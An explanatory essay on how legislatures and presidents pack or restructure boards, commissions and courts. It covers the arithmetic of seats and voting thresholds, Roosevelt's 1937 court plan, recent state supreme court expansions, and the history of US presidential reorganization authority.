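# Board packing and restructuring: how composition rules are overridden and how they might be locked in

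## What is board packing, and which rules does it get round?

Board packing means adding seats to a board, commission or court and filling them with allies to change who holds the deciding votes. Restructuring has the same effect, but works by abolishing, merging, shrinking or recreating a body, or by moving its powers elsewhere. Americans mostly know packing from Franklin Roosevelt's failed 1937 plan to enlarge the Supreme Court, but governments in Argentina, Turkey, Hungary and Poland have carried it out. Any body created by law can be packed, not just a court, including an ethics commission, an election board, a media regulator, or a future board with power to approve, limit or halt the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

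Both practices get round a body's composition rules, which fix its size, its members' terms and qualifications, any party balance, and who appoints them.

### The rules on one ordinary board

The Massachusetts State Ethics Commission is a typical case. The Legislature established it in 1978 to enforce the state's conflict-of-interest and financial disclosure laws, according to the Town of North Reading's *Ethics Commission Overview*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2* of the founding chapter sets the composition rules. The governor appoints three of the five members and names the chair, and the state secretary and the attorney general appoint one each. No more than three members, and no more than two of the governor's appointees, may belong to the same party. Members serve five-year terms and can't serve a second full term. The terms are staggered to end in different years, according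 to the commission's *About the State Ethics Commission*. Two of the three appointing officers must vote to dismiss a member, and they can do so only for listed reasons, such as substantial neglect of duty, gross misconduct or a felony conviction, a limit that lawyers call for-cause protection.

Staggered terms keep any one government from filling every seat at once. Long terms also weaken the appointer's influence. Datla and Revesz (2013) point out in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies* that a president can't use the prospect of reappointment to influence a member whose term runs into the next presidency. Having several selectors (people or institutions that appoint members) stops one official from choosing the whole body, though the governor of Massachusetts still chooses a majority. On the US Commission on Civil Rights, which Datla and Revesz also cover, the president picks four of the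 eight members and Congress picks the other four.

Party caps do constrain presidents' appointments, although they look like the weakest of these rules. A Democratic president could fill a Republican seat with a liberal Republican, and a 1976 report for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that presidents of both parties had been doing much the same. Feinstein and Hemel (2018), in *Partisan Balance with Bite*, used personal campaign contributions to estimate the ideology of 578 appointees to 23 federal agencies between 1979 and 2014, then compared presidents' picks from their own party with their picks from the other. The caps had at most a modest effect until the early 1990s, but a stronger one from the mid-1990s. The Republicans whom Clinton and Obama appointed tended to be quite conservative, and George W. Bush's Democrats quite liberal. The most likely reason is that, as the parties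 sorted themselves by ideology, presidents ran short of like-minded people in the other party.

### Who the rules don't bind

All of those rules limit whoever appoints or dismisses members, not the Legislature, which wrote Section 2 and can rewrite it by passing another act. The Legislature amends the chapter from time to time, and the current text, published as *G.L. c. 268B, the Financial Disclosure Law*, includes changes from an act of 2024.

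Suppose the governor's party holds two of the five seats. An act that enlarged the commission to seven, let the governor fill both new seats from that party and raised the overall party cap from three to four would give the party four of the seven votes. No member loses a seat or has a term cut short, and the cap is still a bare majority. Party balance even makes a body easier to pack, because it tends to keep the two sides nearly level, so two extra seats are enough to change which side has the majority.

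In the US federal government, a president can now get round composition rules more directly, by dismissing members. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) reports that in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that a law can't stop the president from dismissing the heads of independent executive agencies. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent and upheld the firing of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). That commission has five seats, staggered seven-year terms and a cap of three members per party, but the cap doesn't guarantee the other party any seats. President Trump fired both Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and in BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling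 lets Trump fire top official on FTC* Justice Elena Kagan warns that a president with this power may end the agencies' bipartisanship. Changing a board's founding law matters most where members are still protected against dismissal, as they are on paper in Massachusetts.

### Six moves

Whoever controls the founding law has six main ways to change who decides.

1. Adding seats. In 1990 President Carlos Menem of Argentina raised the Supreme Court from five judges to nine, which gave him four seats to fill at once. Sitting members keep their places, and this may be why Kosař and Šipulová (2023), in *Comparative court-packing*, find it the most common technique.
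2. Removing seats, or lowering a retirement age. Argentina's presidents have also cut the court, in 1950 and 1966. Bangladesh lowered its judges' retirement age from 65 to 62 in 1977, with immediate effect, and several justices lost office that day. A cut in seats only subtracts opponents, whereas a lower retirement age also leaves vacancies for the government to fill.
3. Abolishing the body and recreating it. Every term ends along with the old body. For-cause protection may be no help, since formally nobody has dismissed anyone.
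4. Changing the selectors. This works only as fast as seats fall vacant, so it goes well with a move that empties them.
5. Changing the voting or quorum rules. The members stay the same and the number of votes a decision needs changes. The Massachusetts commission needs three votes for any action, however many members it has. With two seats vacant, each remaining member has a veto, and with three vacant the commission can't act at all. If the Legislature enlarged it to seven and left that rule alone, three members of seven could act for the whole.
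6. Moving the powers. The old body keeps its members, staggered terms and party balance, and some other body makes the decisions.

Kosař and Šipulová, two Czech legal scholars, sort court-packing into three strategies. Expanding adds judges. Emptying reduces the number who sit, either by statute or by less visible means. For example, the Czech president Václav Klaus declined to nominate constitutional judges, and in 2017 the head of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal forced its vice-president to take leave for his last months in office. Swapping replaces sitting judges without changing the court's size, through retirement ages, vetting, abusive discipline, forced resignations and, in extreme cases, violence.

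Their definition has five parts. The composition of a court must change. The change must be irregular, meaning that it departs from constitutional norms set earlier. Someone must have brought it about, so a run of deaths among the judges doesn't count. The court must already exist. And the change must create a new majority or restrict the old one. The definition deliberately leaves out intent, so a pension reform that gives a court a new majority as a side effect also counts as packing.

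Adding seats is therefore expanding, cutting seats is emptying, and lowering a retirement age is swapping. Most of the other moves fall outside Kosař and Šipulová's definition of packing. They put abolitions, mergers, new courts, quorum and supermajority rules and the stripping of jurisdiction under a wider heading, "court-curbing", and changing who selects the members doesn't immediately alter who holds a seat. This limit is sensible for supreme and constitutional courts, their subject, because a constitution usually guarantees that the court exists, and abolishing it would be a far more serious step. An ordinary commission has no such guarantee, so one act can abolish it and set up a near-copy under a new name, which removes its members as surely as a purge would. A definition for boards that covered only composition would miss some of the easiest moves. For boards, it also helps to keep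 "packing" for added seats, as American usage long did, and "restructuring" for the rest, since the two have different drawbacks.

### The arithmetic of seats

Suppose a body has *n* members, *f* of whom are allies of whoever controls the law. Suppose also that everyone votes, allies vote together, and allies fill every new seat. Adding *a* seats gives the allies a simple majority when *f* + *a* is more than half of *n* + *a*, which simplifies to *a* > *n* − 2*f*. Removing *r* opponents gives them a majority when *f* is more than half of *n* − *r*, which simplifies to *r* > *n* − 2*f*. With nine members and three allies, *n* − 2*f* is 3, so the allies need either four new seats or four fewer opponents. They would then have seven of thirteen votes or three of five, respectively.

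Replacing opponents takes fewer changes than adding or removing members, because each replacement takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. On a nine-member board, two replacements turn a minority of three into a majority of five. This makes a lower retirement age attractive, since it can force opponents out and open their seats to replacements.

Suppose a decision needs a share q of the votes, such as two-thirds, and f of the board's n members are allies. If a new seats all go to allies, they have enough votes when f + a ≥ q(n + a), so at least (qn − f)/(1 − q) seats must be added. The alternative is to remove at least n − f/q opponents. On a nine-member board with three allies and a two-thirds rule, this means adding (6 − 3) ÷ ⅓ = 9 seats or removing 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 opponents, which rounds up to five.

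| What the allies want (n = 9, f = 3) | Seats to add | Opponents to remove | Opponents to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pass decisions by simple majority | 4 (7 of 13) | 4 (3 of 5) | 2 (5 of 9) |
| To pass decisions by two-thirds | 9 (12 of 18) | 5 (3 of 4) | 3 (6 of 9) |
| To block decisions that need a simple majority | 3 (6 of 12) | 3 (3 of 6) | 2 (5 of 9) |
| To block decisions that need two-thirds | 1 (4 of 10) | 1 (3 of 8) | 1 (4 of 9) |

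Supermajority voting protects a board much better against added seats than against removals, because each new ally also raises the total on which the required share is calculated, while each removal lowers it. If three of nine members are allies, reaching two-thirds takes nine new seats or five removals. Reaching three-quarters takes fifteen new seats but still only five removals. Under unanimity, no number of new seats would be enough, but removing all six opponents would. Capping each party at a bare majority doesn't close this gap. The cap would forbid twelve allies on a board of eighteen if they all came from one party, but it would allow three on a board of four, which is a bare majority. The threshold is also usually set in the same law as the board's other rules, and lowering it from two-thirds to a simple majority reduces the number of new seats needed from nine to four.

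The lower half of the table is more worrying. Allies who only want the body to do nothing need a blocking minority, and a supermajority rule helps them there because one seat is enough. Kosař and Šipulová make a similar point with a court of thirteen on which the government has five judges. Two more seats give it seven of fifteen, which is still a minority but may be enough to stop the court from striking down a statute, depending on the threshold. At three-fifths the new seats are decisive, because the other eight judges could reach the eight votes needed on a court of thirteen but can't reach the nine needed on a court of fifteen. At two-thirds the original five could already block. A two-thirds rule therefore suits a body that must vote before something risky goes ahead, but it makes a body that must vote to stop something easier to capture.

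A majority of seats doesn't always give control of a board. At the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, Democrats outnumbered the Republican chair, Jelena McWilliams, three to one and still couldn't publish a request for information. Phillips explains in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the staff reported to McWilliams, who also set the agenda and decided what came to a vote. A packer who gets the chair may therefore need fewer seats than the formulas give. A packer may also need fewer seats on a court that sits in panels, where a majority in the right panel can be enough.

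### Telling reform from packing

Bodies sometimes need more or fewer members. In January 2026 Utah enlarged its Supreme Court from five justices to seven. A supporter cited the number of filings and the complexity of cases, according to the Davis Journal's *Governor signs bill increasing number of Utah Supreme Court justices* (2026). Republican leaders denied packing the court and said that states of similar population have seven justices, according to the Kiowa County Press' *Utah Legislature passes bill to expand Utah Supreme Court*. The bill also created judgeships on the Court of Appeals and in three district courts (Deseret News, 2026), as one would expect if the aim was to relieve the courts.

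The case on the other side is stronger. The Associated Press reported that the judiciary hadn't asked for more justices and that, a week before the governor signed the bill, the Legislature had asked the same court to overturn a redistricting ruling that favored Democrats. House Democrats said there was no meaningful backlog, and the State Bar opposed the expansion. KUER's *2 more justices* (2026) reports that the bill passed in nine working days and took effect at once because more than two-thirds of each chamber had voted for it. Democrats were united against it, so the two-thirds vote didn't reflect agreement between the parties. The remedy also doesn't fit the reason given for it, because if every justice sits on every case, two more justices mean two more people to consult. Legal experts told the Associated Press that the change could make the court less efficient. Two more seats can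 turn a 3–2 defeat into a 4–3 win, though they can't reverse a unanimous defeat.

The Czech Supreme Administrative Court grew from 13 judges in 2003 to 33 in 2020, proportionally a far bigger change than Utah's. Kosař and Šipulová don't count this as packing, because the growth stretched over several presidents and justice ministers and each step needed the chief justice's consent. On similar grounds, they don't count the near-doubling of the European Union's General Court as packing either, since the politicians behind the reform had gone by the time the seats were filled. They do doubt that the General Court's expansion was necessary.

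This suggests judging sponsors' intentions by whether they would accept a version in which somebody else fills the seats, rather than by asking them what they meant. The new appointments could wait until after the next election, or a selector from outside the governing party could make them. Either condition would deny a packer nearly everything they wanted, with little loss to an honest reformer. If a backlog can't wait, the outside selector can still fill the seats at once.

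A merger that saves money should be compared with ways of saving that leave the members in place. Say a government merges two five-member commissions and ends all ten terms. Most of the saving will usually come from shared staff and offices, which the government could get without removing anyone, for instance by seating all ten members until their terms run out. If it ends the terms anyway, the budget doesn't explain why. In *Court-Packing in Comparative Perspective*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, Rosalind Dixon similarly treats the available alternatives and the reform's stated purpose as evidence. European courts have their own legal tests for bad-faith reorganizations.

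The opposition's agreement is the most reassuring sign, and Kosař and Šipulová come close to requiring it. They argue that a plan justified only by efficiency or better representation needs cross-party support, approval in a constitutional referendum, or the backing of outside experts. Roosevelt also claimed efficiency, and the Supreme Court quickly refuted him. But two parties can agree to divide new seats between themselves and shut out everyone else. Consent also doesn't prevent later capture. Kosař and Šipulová use Turkey's 2010 referendum as their example of voter approval, but they also cite the scholar Tom Daly, who counts the remaking of Turkey's Constitutional Court among reforms that began with a justification and ended in capture.

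In *Court-Packing*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, Mark Tushnet doubts that any test of this kind can work. He argues that nobody can judge a packing plan apart from the political program it serves, and that Kosař and Šipulová's attempt to do so is the best available but fails. He may be right about past cases, where the program is known and people can say whether it was worth the damage. But someone writing the rules of a new board doesn't know whose program a future packing plan would serve, so they can only use tests that don't depend on knowing it.

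## Why did Roosevelt's 1937 court plan fail when earlier changes to the Court's size had passed?

The US Constitution provides for "one supreme Court" without saying how many justices sit on it, so Congress sets the number by ordinary statute and changed it seven times between 1801 and 1869. In February 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for up to six more seats. He had just won re-election in a landslide and his party held more than three-quarters of the Senate, yet his bill never reached a final vote.

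### Seven changes in seventy years

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, lists the acts that set the Court's size and the number of seats each authorized. Most of the practical reasons below come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937), which recommended rejecting Roosevelt's bill and argued that it had no historical precedent. *How many judges does it take to make a Supreme Court?* and law professor Marin Levy's *Packing and Unpacking State Courts* (2020) put more weight on politics.

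| Act | Seats | Practical reason | Political motive or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1801 | 6 to 5, at the next vacancy | Justices would no longer sit as trial judges | Outgoing Federalists wanted to deny Thomas Jefferson an appointment |
| 1802 | Back to 6 | Justices went back to trial work | Jefferson's party undid the Federalists' act |
| 1807 | 6 to 7 | New circuit for Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee | Jefferson gained an appointment |
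| 1837 | 7 to 9 | Two new circuits as the country grew | Andrew Jackson's party gained two appointments |
| 1863 | 9 to 10 | New circuit for the Pacific coast | Abraham Lincoln gained an appointment in wartime |
| 1866 | 10 to 7, as seats fell vacant | Ten justices seemed too many | Congress wanted to deny Andrew Johnson appointments |
| 1869 | Up to 9 | One justice for each of nine circuits | Congress trusted the new president, Ulysses Grant |

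Scholars disagree about why Congress made the earlier changes to the Court's size. According to Joanna Lampe (2020), in *"Court Packing"*, a briefing for the Congressional Research Service, some think practical needs justify most or all of the changes, while one maintains that Congress meant every change to affect partisan or ideological control. Congress did have practical reasons to add seats. Justices then spent much of their time trying cases in regional circuits, and the law professor Stephen Vladeck notes that Congress added seats along with new circuits in 1807, 1837 and 1863.

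Partisan and administrative motives can coexist. A party that sees a need for a new circuit has good reason to create it while its own president can fill the seat. In 1826 both houses passed bills for three more justices but couldn't agree on a final text, and Congress didn't add seats until March 3, 1837, Jackson's last full day in office. The 1866 cut is the hardest to defend on administrative grounds, and even the Senate Judiciary Committee made little effort to do so.

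### The judges who lost their courts

Besides restoring a seat, the 1802 repeal took the more drastic step of abolishing the circuit courts that the Federalists had created in 1801. President John Adams had filled their sixteen judgeships in his last weeks in office. Federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour", which in practice means for life unless Congress impeaches them. Jefferson's majority ended the sixteen judges' work and salaries without impeaching any of them. Congress also changed the Supreme Court's calendar so that the justices couldn't meet until February 1803.

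*Stuart v. Laird* (1803), the challenge that reached the justices, was brought by a man resisting a judgment against him rather than by one of the displaced judges. He argued that Congress couldn't move his case from an abolished circuit court to its replacement, and that justices couldn't sit as circuit judges without a separate appointment. The Court rejected both arguments without dissent, holding that Congress could set up lower courts and transfer cases between them, and that years of practice had settled the question of circuit duty. The short opinion left the repeal in place without deciding whether Congress could end a life appointment by abolishing the judge's court.

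Sitting Supreme Court justices are better protected from removal than lower-court judges because the Constitution requires their court to exist. Lampe concludes that removing a sitting justice by shrinking the Court would violate life tenure. The acts of 1801 and 1866 avoided this problem by providing for seats to be eliminated only when they became vacant. Adding seats does not raise the problem, and most scholars agree that Congress can do it by statute.

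### What Roosevelt asked for

The Court had struck down several of the main laws of the New Deal, Roosevelt's program against the Depression. Four of the nine justices, Willis Van Devanter, James McReynolds, George Sutherland and Pierce Butler, almost always voted against such laws. Three others usually voted to uphold them. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Justice Owen Roberts sided sometimes with one group and sometimes with the other.

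Roosevelt's bill let the president appoint an extra judge to a federal court whenever a judge there had turned 70, had served at least ten years and hadn't resigned or retired within six months. It allowed up to fifty extra judges across the federal courts and up to fifteen justices on the Supreme Court. Six justices were already over 70, so Roosevelt could have added six at once. Four new justices voting with the three friendly ones would have made a majority.

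In his February 5 message to Congress, *Judicial Branch Reorganization Plan*, Roosevelt (1937) presented his court plan as a matter of efficiency. He wrote that the courts had too few people for their growing and more complex work, and that Congress had changed the number or duties of judges in almost every decade since 1789.

The Senate Judiciary Committee easily rebutted the claim that the plan would reduce delay. The bill tied new judgeships to the age of sitting judges instead of the number of waiting cases. Only 25 of 237 federal judges were over 70, and the courts with the oldest judges had the best records for getting through their work. A president could also appoint someone a month short of 70, who could serve ten years before the rule applied. If an old judge retired, the court got no extra judge, so the rule made sense as a way to push judges out but not as a cure for delay. Later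 in 1937 the senior federal judges asked for sixteen more lower-court judges, as TIME reported, and said that the number of courts behind schedule had halved in a year.

In a radio address on March 9, Roosevelt gave his real reason for the plan. He accused the Court's majority of ruling on the wisdom of laws and said the country had to "save the Constitution from the Court and the Court from itself". This argument was more honest and probably better, but it came a month late, and his opponents could now quote it against his original explanation.

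### From February to July

The decisive opposition came from Democrats. Hatton Sumners, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, refused to support the bill, so the administration started in the Senate. Burton Wheeler of Montana, a progressive who had backed much of the New Deal, led the resistance there, and Republicans mostly kept quiet so that the fight wouldn't look partisan. On March 22, Wheeler read out a letter from Chief Justice Hughes saying the Court was up to date with its work and more justices would slow it down.

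Then the Court began ruling for the government. On March 29, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women by five votes to four, ten months after striking down a similar law from New York. On April 12, again by five to four, it upheld the Wagner Act, which protected workers' right to organize. On May 18 Van Devanter announced his retirement, made easier by a March law that let justices retire on full pay. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted ten to eight against the bill the same day. On May 24 the Court upheld the Social Security Act.

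The Senate Judiciary Committee's report came out on June 14, and seven of the ten senators who signed it were Democrats. Besides defending judicial independence, the committee pointed out how absurd it was that the personal plans of a few men over 70 would decide the size of the Court. Van Devanter's departure had cut the possible maximum from fifteen justices to fourteen, which could split seven to seven, and another retirement would cut it to thirteen. According to the Auckland Star's *Court Reforms* (1937), the senators wanted a defeat so emphatic that nobody would try anything like it again.

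Roosevelt fell back on a compromise that allowed one extra justice a year for each justice over 75. Its survival depended on the Senate majority leader, Joseph Robinson, who had collected promises of support from colleagues and expected a seat on the Court. Robinson died on July 14. Eight days later the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which ended it.

### Did the threat change the Court's votes?

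Roberts cast the deciding vote against New York's minimum wage in 1936 and for Washington's in 1937. Roosevelt's plan probably did not prompt this change, which wits called "the switch in time that saved nine". The justices voted on *West Coast Hotel* in private on December 19, 1936, almost seven weeks before Roosevelt announced the plan, which he had kept secret even from most of his allies in Congress. Roberts voted to uphold Washington's law, but the justices split four to four because Harlan Stone was ill, and the case had to wait for him.

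Roberts explained himself in a 1945 memorandum, which Justice Felix Frankfurter published in 1955, after Roberts's death. He wrote that New York's lawyers hadn't asked the Court to overrule the old precedent against minimum wages, so he hadn't considered doing it. Friedman, in *A reaffirmation*, defends the memorandum as genuine but notes that scholars have often found its explanation inadequate. One reason is that Roberts had joined a 1936 opinion that reaffirmed the precedent.

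Roberts voted in *West Coast Hotel* in December, before Roosevelt announced the plan, so the plan can't have caused that vote. Politics still may have, since Roosevelt had won his landslide in November, and *The Switch In Time That Saved Nine*, a student thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, ties Roberts's shift to that election. The Court heard the Wagner Act cases a few days after the announcement, according to *The Court-Packing Plan and the Commerce Clause*, so Roberts and Hughes knew about the plan when they voted in those cases. Roberts left few papers, and his motives there will probably stay uncertain. The popular story that the plan changed the Court's votes may therefore be right about the labor rulings, which were more important than the minimum-wage decision in *West Coast Hotel*.

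### Why the bill failed

Much of the norm against court packing, the usual explanation for the plan's failure, developed after 1937. Levy, following the legal scholar Tara Leigh Grove, traces it to the following decades, when politicians of both parties increasingly treated Roosevelt's plan as a cautionary example. In 1937 there was a looser attachment to independent courts, but it was strong enough that two-thirds of the newspapers that had endorsed Roosevelt opposed the plan at once, before the Court had made any concessions.

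Division among Democrats explains more. Republicans held fewer than twenty Senate seats, so most of the seventy votes to send the bill back to committee came from the president's own party. Democrats who disliked the plan might still have accepted two or three new seats if the Court had gone on striking down the New Deal. But after the Court upheld New Deal laws in April and May, Roosevelt was asking them to take a large political risk for rulings he was already getting. That seems to have made defeat nearly certain, when party division alone had only made it possible.

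The earlier changes had been much easier to vote for. Those of 1807, 1837 and 1863 added only one or two seats each and came with new circuits, which needed justices to travel there and hold trials. Justices had stopped doing this long before 1937, so Roosevelt had no comparable reason to offer, and he wanted to add six seats at once. By mid-1941 he had nonetheless filled seven of the nine seats through ordinary vacancies.

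### How strong is the norm now?

Congress has not changed the Supreme Court's size since 1869, so state courts offer better evidence about the norm against doing so. Levy searched the National Center for State Courts' legislation database and newsletters for bills to change the size of a state's highest court. She found more than twenty bills in eleven states over about ten years. Six states considered adding seats and five considered removing them, but only Arizona and Georgia passed a law.

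Levy doesn't claim to prove anyone's motive, and in Alabama, Pennsylvania and Louisiana the link to packing is weak. Other sponsors made little effort to hide their motives. A 2013 bill in Washington State would have cut the court from nine justices to five and made the justices draw straws in public to decide who left. In 2011 Florida's House passed a plan to split the supreme court in two and send its three most senior members, all Democratic appointees, to the criminal half, but the Florida Senate stopped it.

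Arizona expanded its supreme court from five justices to seven in 2016, after failed attempts in 2011 and 2015. The chief justice objected that the caseload didn't require more justices. Republican governors had already appointed four of the five, so the new seats only enlarged an existing majority. Georgia expanded its court from seven to nine the same year, which turned a 4–3 majority of Democratic appointees into a 5–4 majority of Republican appointees. Both states could make the change by statute, and both had Republican legislatures that could count on a Republican governor to choose the new justices.

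Utah's enlargement in 2026 followed the same pattern. The House passed it 57 to 18, and it was the first enlargement of a state supreme court since 2016, according to Deseret News. The governor appoints Utah's justices with the state Senate's approval, and the Associated Press noted that the new justices could be seated in time to rule on the state's congressional map. Three successes among so many attempts suggest that packing is still politically risky. But Levy points out that sponsors in several states tried again after losing, which would be surprising if packing were really taboo.

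At the federal level, the norm has weakened mainly among Democrats. In a 2019 Marquette Law School survey, 57% of respondents opposed enlarging the Supreme Court and 43% favored it, with Democrats evenly split. On September 2, 2026, the House voted 212 to 206 for a constitutional amendment fixing the Court at nine justices, far short of the two-thirds it needed. De Guzman (2026) reports in *How Democrats Are Pushing for a Supreme Court Overhaul* that members voted largely along party lines.

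Democrats then won both houses in November. The day after the election, *Democrats Need to Talk About Supreme Court Expansion Now* (Balls and Strikes, 2026), a commentary in favor of new seats, cited projections of 258 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Chuck Schumer, the incoming Senate majority leader, has declined to rule out adding justices (Roark, *Schumer Won't Rule Out Adding Justices to a Court He Calls MAGA*, 2026).

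None of this makes new seats likely before 2029. Ending a filibuster takes sixty senators, so fifty-five can't do it unless they change the Senate's rules. President Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats don't have the votes in either house to override him. Even if the bill became law, Trump would choose the nominees. Advocates seem to have drawn the same conclusion, because the $8 million campaign described in *Million-Dollar Court-Packing Blitz* (Camp, 2026) is aimed at the Democrats who may run for president in 2028.

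## Can a US president dissolve an independent commission by reorganizing the government?

A president can't dissolve an independent commission alone, because Congress creates federal commissions by statute and abolishing one takes another statute. But for much of the period between 1932 and 1984, Congress let presidents submit plans to merge, move or abolish agencies, and under most versions of the law a plan took effect unless Congress voted to stop it. Roosevelt needed both houses to approve his court plan in 1937, but two years later he could reorganize many executive agencies unless both houses objected.

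### How silence became consent

Herbert Hoover had wanted this power since he was secretary of commerce in the 1920s, and Congress granted it in 1932, while he was president. The table follows the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025).

| Version | What it took to stop a plan | Independent commissions |
|---|---|---|
| 1932 | A vote of either house within 60 days | No plan could abolish any agency |
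| 1933 | An ordinary law, which the president could veto | Plans could abolish them |
| 1939 | A vote of both houses | 21 named agencies exempt, many of them regulators |
| 1945 | A vote of both houses | 11 named agencies partly protected |
| 1949 | A vote of either house | No exemption |
| 1977 | A vote of either house | No plan could abolish, merge or transfer a whole independent regulatory agency |
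| 1984 | Nothing, since a plan failed unless both houses approved it | Same as 1977 |

An ordinary bill can die because a committee ignores it, time runs out or amendments split its supporters. A reorganization plan took effect unless Congress blocked it, so delay and inattention helped the president. The 1933 version, which Congress passed at the bottom of the Depression just before Roosevelt took office, was the most generous to the president. He could veto any law against his own plan, so opponents effectively needed two-thirds of both houses. Under the 1939 and 1945 versions, opponents had to win in both houses to stop a plan. From 1949 either house could block a plan alone, so a president needed almost as much support as for a bill, but still benefited from a fixed timetable and a ban on amendments.

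Congress tightened and loosened the limits on what a reorganization plan could contain over the years. In 1939 it allowed a plan to abolish an agency only if the agency had no functions left. This was a weak safeguard, because the same plan could first transfer the functions elsewhere. The stricter 1977 limits protected independent regulatory agencies and stopped plans from abolishing enforcement functions or programs created by statute. A Senate committee explained that Congress had made the regulators independent because their work was sensitive, so only regular legislation should abolish them. A plan could still change the duties of a commission's members or take away some of its functions, as long as this didn't amount to abolishing the commission.

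The Supreme Court ended the arrangement in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case. It held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president, so a vote of one house, or of both without the president, has no legal force. Members of Congress worried that the ruling cast doubt on every plan already in effect, so Congress passed a law ratifying them all. Congress also rewrote the authority to require a joint resolution approving each plan, which both houses must pass and the president must sign. Reagan signed this version on November 8, 1984, and it expired on December 31. Congress wasn't in session between those dates, so he never had a chance to use it. By then, presidents had submitted more than 100 plans, most of which took effect.

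### What the plans did to boards

In 1950 President Harry Truman sent Congress plans to move control of staff, spending and daily administration at seven regulatory commissions from the members as a group to the chair. The Senate rejected the plans for the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the National Labor Relations Board, but the other four took effect. The plan for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also let the president pick the chair, whom the commissioners had previously chosen. No commissioner lost a seat, but a chair with those powers can hold off a hostile majority, as McWilliams did at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. President Trump used the power to pick the FTC's chair on his first day back in office in January 2025, when Democrats still held three of its five seats, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Slaughter*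 (2026).

Other plans went further and abolished whole boards. In 1950, one of Truman's plans replaced the five-member Maritime Commission with a three-member board and a new agency, both inside the Commerce Department. In 1961, President John Kennedy abolished that board too and gave its regulatory work to a new Federal Maritime Commission. Both changes ended the sitting members' terms early without anyone dismissing them.

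In 1978, Jimmy Carter used a reorganization plan to take away most of the Civil Service Commission's functions without removing its members. The commission had three members, no more than two from the same party, and had run federal hiring since 1883. Carter's plan renamed it the Merit Systems Protection Board and moved those functions to a new Office of Personnel Management under a single director. The 1977 limits didn't prevent this, presumably because the commission managed the government's own workforce and didn't regulate private business.

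Congress did sometimes use its veto. The House rejected all eleven orders Hoover submitted after losing the 1932 election. In 1961 Congress rejected Kennedy's plans to let members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the National Labor Relations Board delegate more of their work. This was the second time in eleven years that Congress had protected the last two from a president of its own majority party. The veto therefore protected the big regulators, which attentive committees and industries supported, better than it protected bodies with fewer defenders.

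### The attempt to revive the authority

Reagan, George W. Bush and Barack Obama all asked Congress to renew the authority, without success. In February 2025 Representative James Comer and Senator Mike Lee introduced nearly identical bills to renew it. Comer's is H.R. 1295, the *Reorganizing Government Act of 2025*, and Lee's is S. 583, which the Congressional Research Service misprints in places as S. 538.

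The bill would bring back the 1984 procedure, in which both houses must approve a plan, but remove its most important limits. A plan could abolish, merge or transfer an independent regulatory agency, and could end enforcement functions and statutory programs. The bill adds one new restriction, that no plan may cause a net increase in federal workers or spending, but doesn't specify who would check the figures. Congress would have to vote within 90 days, and senators couldn't filibuster, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Chairman Comer and Senator Lee Introduce Bill* (2025).

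Comer and Lee argue that a government with more than 400 executive agencies has become wasteful, and that Congress should at least give the president's proposals an up-or-down vote. Obama made the case better in 2012, when he wanted to merge six trade and business bodies into one. He said committees fight to protect their jurisdiction and lobbyists defend arrangements only they know how to navigate, so agencies pile up.

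Opponents answer that Congress can already reorganize the government. It created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, and in 2010 it abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a banking regulator. Connolly (2025), then the senior Democrat on Comer's committee, called the bill a desperate attempt to bypass Congress's normal process. A leaflet from his office, the House Oversight Democrats' *FACTS on Republicans’ “Dismantling Government Act” (H.R. 1295)*, warns that simple majorities could abolish the National Labor Relations Board. Members couldn't amend a plan, so they could save one agency only by voting down the whole plan.

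The leaflet overstates the power by calling it "unilateral", since both houses would have to approve every plan. But the Democrats are right about the filibuster. A statutory commission's main protection today is that a bill to abolish it usually needs sixty votes in the Senate, and H.R. 1295 would reduce that to a simple majority. In 2018 a Senate committee found a sensible compromise for an earlier version of the bill. A plan would have needed three-fifths of the Senate unless at least five senators from each party sponsored it. This would have kept most of the speed without letting one party abolish a commission by itself. Members of both parties supported it in committee, but the full Senate never took it up.

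H.R. 1295 now has little chance of passing. The committee approved it 23 to 20 in March 2025 and reported it to the full House in January 2026, the last action listed by the vote tracker wtfvote.us. The authority it would grant expires on December 31, 2026, so even if Congress passed the bill at once, the president would have less than a month to submit a plan. If it doesn't pass, it will lapse in January, when the new Congress meets with Democrats in control of both houses.

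### Absorbing an agency without permission

Presidents need no special authority to reassign tasks that Congress gave to the president personally, and agency heads can often reorganize their own offices. But if Congress gave a function to a particular agency, the president can't transfer it to another, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025). Justice Department lawyers have taken the same view of transfers between Cabinet departments.

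The best-known test came in 1973. President Richard Nixon asked Congress for no further money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency, and the agency's head told grant recipients to start closing their programs. A federal district court ordered the agency's head to stop, holding that he couldn't end the programs or the office without new legislation. This is only one trial court's ruling, and there are few other cases, perhaps because it is hard to find someone with legal standing to challenge a reorganization.

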